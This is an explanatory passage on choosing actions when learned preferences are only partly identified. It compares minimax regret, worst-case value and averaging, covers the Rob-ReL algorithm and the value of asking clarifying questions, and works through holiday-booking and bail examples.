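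The table also assumes that the assistant commits to one trip. If it books A with probability 1/3 and D with probability 2/3, the expected regret is 4.3 in both cases, which is lower than 6. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) similarly finds that when either of two treatments could be better, randomising balances the regret from the two possible mistakes. According to a review, *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), many rules can achieve the smallest worst-case regret, and one proposal is to use the one that randomises least. A low expected regret may be little comfort for a single holiday, since a museum lover still has a one in three chance of being sent on the trek.

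### Robust reward learning

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn worst-case choice into a general method. Let L(R, x) be the loss from giving answer x when R is the true reward function. The method chooses the x that minimises

the largest L(R, x) over all R in the identified set.

If x is a policy and L is its regret, this is minimax regret. Lazzati and Metelli call the resulting worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the data for the task. It is 6 for the holiday bookings if the assistant must commit to one trip.

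This number adds something to the test by Skalse and colleagues, which asks only whether the ambiguity could change the decision. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 0 and 0 under one reward function, and 0.9, 1 and 0 under another. The best actions differ, so the data fail the test, but always taking the first action loses at most 0.1. (Lazzati and Metelli add that an even mixture of the first two actions would be better. That is a slip, because the mixture loses 0.5 under the first reward function.)

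Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, handles a narrower task, which is to estimate how much more a person values one policy than another.

1. It turns each piece of feedback into a limit on the rewards. If the person preferred one course of events to another, for example, its total reward must be at least as high.
2. Within those limits, it searches for the reward function that makes the difference between the policies largest and the one that makes it smallest.
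3. It reports the midpoint of the two differences. Half the distance between them is the largest possible error.

Both searches are convex problems. The algorithm solves them by adjusting the rewards and the penalties for breaking the limits in turn.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with high probability, the error is at most the uninformativeness plus a small amount ε. The data and computation needed grow only polynomially with the size of the problem and with 1/ε. More data and computation reduce ε but not the uninformativeness. The guarantee assumes that the feedback contains no mistakes, apart from a stated tolerance for demonstrations, and that some reward function satisfies every limit by some margin.

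The only experiment is a small illustration in which a simulated person, Alice, values three kinds of object along a three-lane road: a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The algorithm has to estimate how much more Alice values always steering right than always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the difference could still be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm answered 0.2, the midpoint, and reported that it could be off by up to 0.82. Picking any reward function that fits the feedback, as most methods do, could have produced an error of up to 1.64.

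The range is enough to make a minimax-regret choice, which minimises the worst possible loss, even though it doesn't show which policy Alice prefers. Steering right could lose at most 0.62 and steering left could lose up to 1.02, so the rule picks right. With two options and no randomising, the rule always picks the option favoured by the midpoint of the bounds. *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) derives this result for medical and other treatments.

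The phone company that wanted to make the more popular plan the default can use the same shortcut. Its range for plan A is 30% to 60%, with a midpoint of 45%, so it should choose B, assuming that getting the preferred plan is worth the same to everyone. For the pension plan, the midpoint of 49.1% and 85.9% is 67.5%, which favours automatic enrolment.

A midpoint between two possible preferences can be a good basis for a decision even if it doesn't describe anyone's actual preference. For example, the browsing logs fit an average of either 2 or 10 wanted items per session, but not the midpoint of 6.

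Applying the method to whole policies requires searching for the reward function that makes each candidate look worst. Regan and Boutilier add these reward functions to a list one at a time and recompute the best policy after each addition. Their exact version was practical only for small problems, but a faster approximation had an average error well under 10%. More compute would therefore help find the minimax-regret policy.

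### When the worst case has no limit

Worst-case rules can fail if the identified set is too wide. Lazzati and Metelli give an example in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), a paper on applying learned rewards in new environments. In their example, every policy has infinite worst-case regret, so minimax regret gives no reason to choose one over another.

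The trainee doctor's choice is similar. Before the rural hospital closed, the trainee's choices showed only that the two hospitals were worth 5 on average. The placement scheme now leads only to the city hospital, which could be worth −1,000 or 1,010. The safe post is worth 7, so recommending the scheme risks a regret of 1,007, and recommending the safe post risks a regret of 1,003. If rewards have no limits, the worst-case regret is infinite for both. If all rewards lie between 0 and 10, it is 7 for the scheme and 3 for the safe post, so the safe post is clearly the more cautious recommendation.

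Setting such a limit is often reasonable, but the limit has to come from outside the data. Lazzati and Metelli point out that nobody knows what bias a particular limit introduces.

Even a bounded set can make these rules very cautious. In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) consider choices in which the preferences are known but the effects on individuals are not. In one of their examples, 86% of arrestees avoid rearrest if a judge sets cash bail, and 83% do if the judge releases them without it. Bail could be preventing 2.4 rearrests per 100 people and causing none, or preventing 16.7 and causing 14.3, and the rates would be the same.

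Suppose the judge thinks causing a rearrest is twice as bad as preventing one is good. The net benefit of bail over release is then between −11.9 (16.7 − 2 × 14.3) and 2.4. A judge who looks only at the worst case will reject bail, even though it may be the better choice. Koch and colleagues warn that choosing by the worst case over sharp bounds can be conservative and may produce no recommendation, especially with many options. Further assumptions can help. For example, if bail never causes a rearrest, the judge should set it.

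An assistant that rejects every action that is bad under at least one preference in the set may end up doing nothing. Doing nothing also has consequences, so it belongs in the table as another option. If staying at home is worth 0 under both reward functions, the beach resort is better than staying at home under both, and even the most cautious assistant should book it.

### Weights without evidence

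Weighted choice always produces an answer, but the answer can come from the weights rather than the data. Spreading the weight evenly over all reward functions doesn't make the choice neutral. Lazzati and Metelli show this with a small problem in which a person could follow any of four fixed policies. If every reward is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and the person is very patient, one of these policies is optimal with probability 1/6 instead of 1/4, so the weights favour some policies before the investigator has observed any behaviour.

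Lazzati and Metelli propose weights that make every such policy equally likely. The policy with the highest average value is then the best one for the average reward function. If the person acts optimally, that function gives 1 for each action the person took in a state they visited, and 0 for the other actions there. In the housing example, moving into the house and staying there would each earn 1.

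This is easy to compute, but it rewards repeating the person's actions regardless of what those actions now lead to. That may be wrong in a new environment, where the ambiguity matters most. Treating all policies as equally likely is also an assumption about people.

The action with the highest average value can be terrible under one of the preferences that fit the data. A trip worth 1,000 to a mountain lover and −900 to a museum lover averages 50, far above the other four. Accepting that risk could be justified if the equal weights came from good evidence about similar travellers and the values already account for how bad the worst outcome is. But if the weights are equal only because there is no evidence about which preference is more likely, choosing by the average does nothing to protect a museum lover.

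Minimax regret doesn't always protect people either. In the example of the platform that could create a craving in a user and satisfy it, leaving the user alone is worth 10, while creating the craving is worth either 1,000 or nothing. The maximum regret is 990 for leaving the user alone and only 10 for creating the craving, so minimax regret selects creating the craving, as the average did. Of the three rules, only worst-case value selects leaving the user alone.

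### The value of a further question

With equal weights, the trek has the lowest average regret of the four trips, (0 + 8)/2 = 4. The assistant could remove this loss by asking the person whether they prefer mountains or museums before choosing. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the term "irreducible regret" for a similar loss, which arises when a policy can't determine which of two environments it is in.

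Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, calculate whether a question is worth asking with the formula

net value = (expected value of the best action after the answer) − (value of the best action now) − (cost of asking).

If the person always answers correctly, the assistant books A or B and gets an average of (12 + 8)/2 = 10. Without asking, it gets 6. The question is worth 4 before subtracting the penalty for asking, the same as the average regret. *Act or Clarify* (2026) explains that the two are always equal when the answer would remove all uncertainty.

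A less reliable answer is worth less.

| Chance that the answer is right | Trip after "mountains" | Trip after "museums" | Average value | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | A | B | 10 | 4 |
| 75% | A | B | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| 60% | A | D | 6.35 | 0.35 |
| 52% | A | A | 6 | 0 |

In the last row, the answer still contains a little information, but the assistant would book the trek whatever the person said, so it should not ask.

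How much value an assistant should give up to ask a question also depends on the rule it uses. A perfect answer raises the worst-case value from 5.5 to 8 and cuts the largest regret from 6 to 0. If asking reduces the value by 5, an assistant using minimax regret should ask, but one using either of the other rules should act without asking.

These calculations favour questions that affect the decision over questions that merely reduce uncertainty. Regan and Boutilier tested this on random problems with 50 unknown rewards. Their method asked whether a particular reward was above some number, focusing on rewards that mattered to the current best policy or to the rival policy that could outperform it by the most. It found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, with 67.8% of the original uncertainty about the rewards remaining. Always asking about the most uncertain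 reward left only 15.6% of the uncertainty, but reduced regret more slowly.

If mistakes are easy to correct, acting first can be better than asking. Suppose asking a question lowers the score by 1, and so does changing the booking. An assistant that books the trek and switches to the museum tour if the person objects averages (12 + 7)/2 = 9.5. One that asks first gets 10 − 1 = 9. If changing the booking lowers the score by 3, booking first averages only 8.5, so the assistant should ask.

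*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that makes this comparison. On a household planning task, it satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, while a model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Assistants that relied on general reasoning tended to ask fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased. This is worrying because longer reasoning can't replace an answer that only the user has. However, language models played the users in these tests, and real people may be less clear about what they want.

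### When no available question helps

Some questions get the same answer under every reward function in the set. If the assistant asks the person to choose again between last year's trips, a mountain lover and a museum lover would both repeat the earlier answers. The weights would stay at 50:50, so the question has zero value and only wastes the person's time. The assistant should act on one of the three rules or look for another kind of evidence, such as the person's choice between gambles.

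The assistant can't use the formula to detect that its behavioural model is wrong, because the formula uses that model both to predict the answer and to interpret it. An assistant that assumes honest, competent answers will value the question about mountains at 4, even if that assumption is wrong. If the planner could be anything, no answer rules out any reward function, so the limit of half the maximum regret still applies however many questions the assistant asks.

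Sometimes the assistant can learn what a person loves only by booking a trip. Suppose it books ten holidays for the same person. Their reaction to a trek would show whether they love mountains or museums, but their reaction to a beach holiday would not. If the assistant applies the worst-case rule to each holiday separately, it books ten beach holidays, worth 55 in total. Booking one trek and then the person's favourite trip nine times is better in either case, worth 120 to a mountain lover and 72 to a museum lover.
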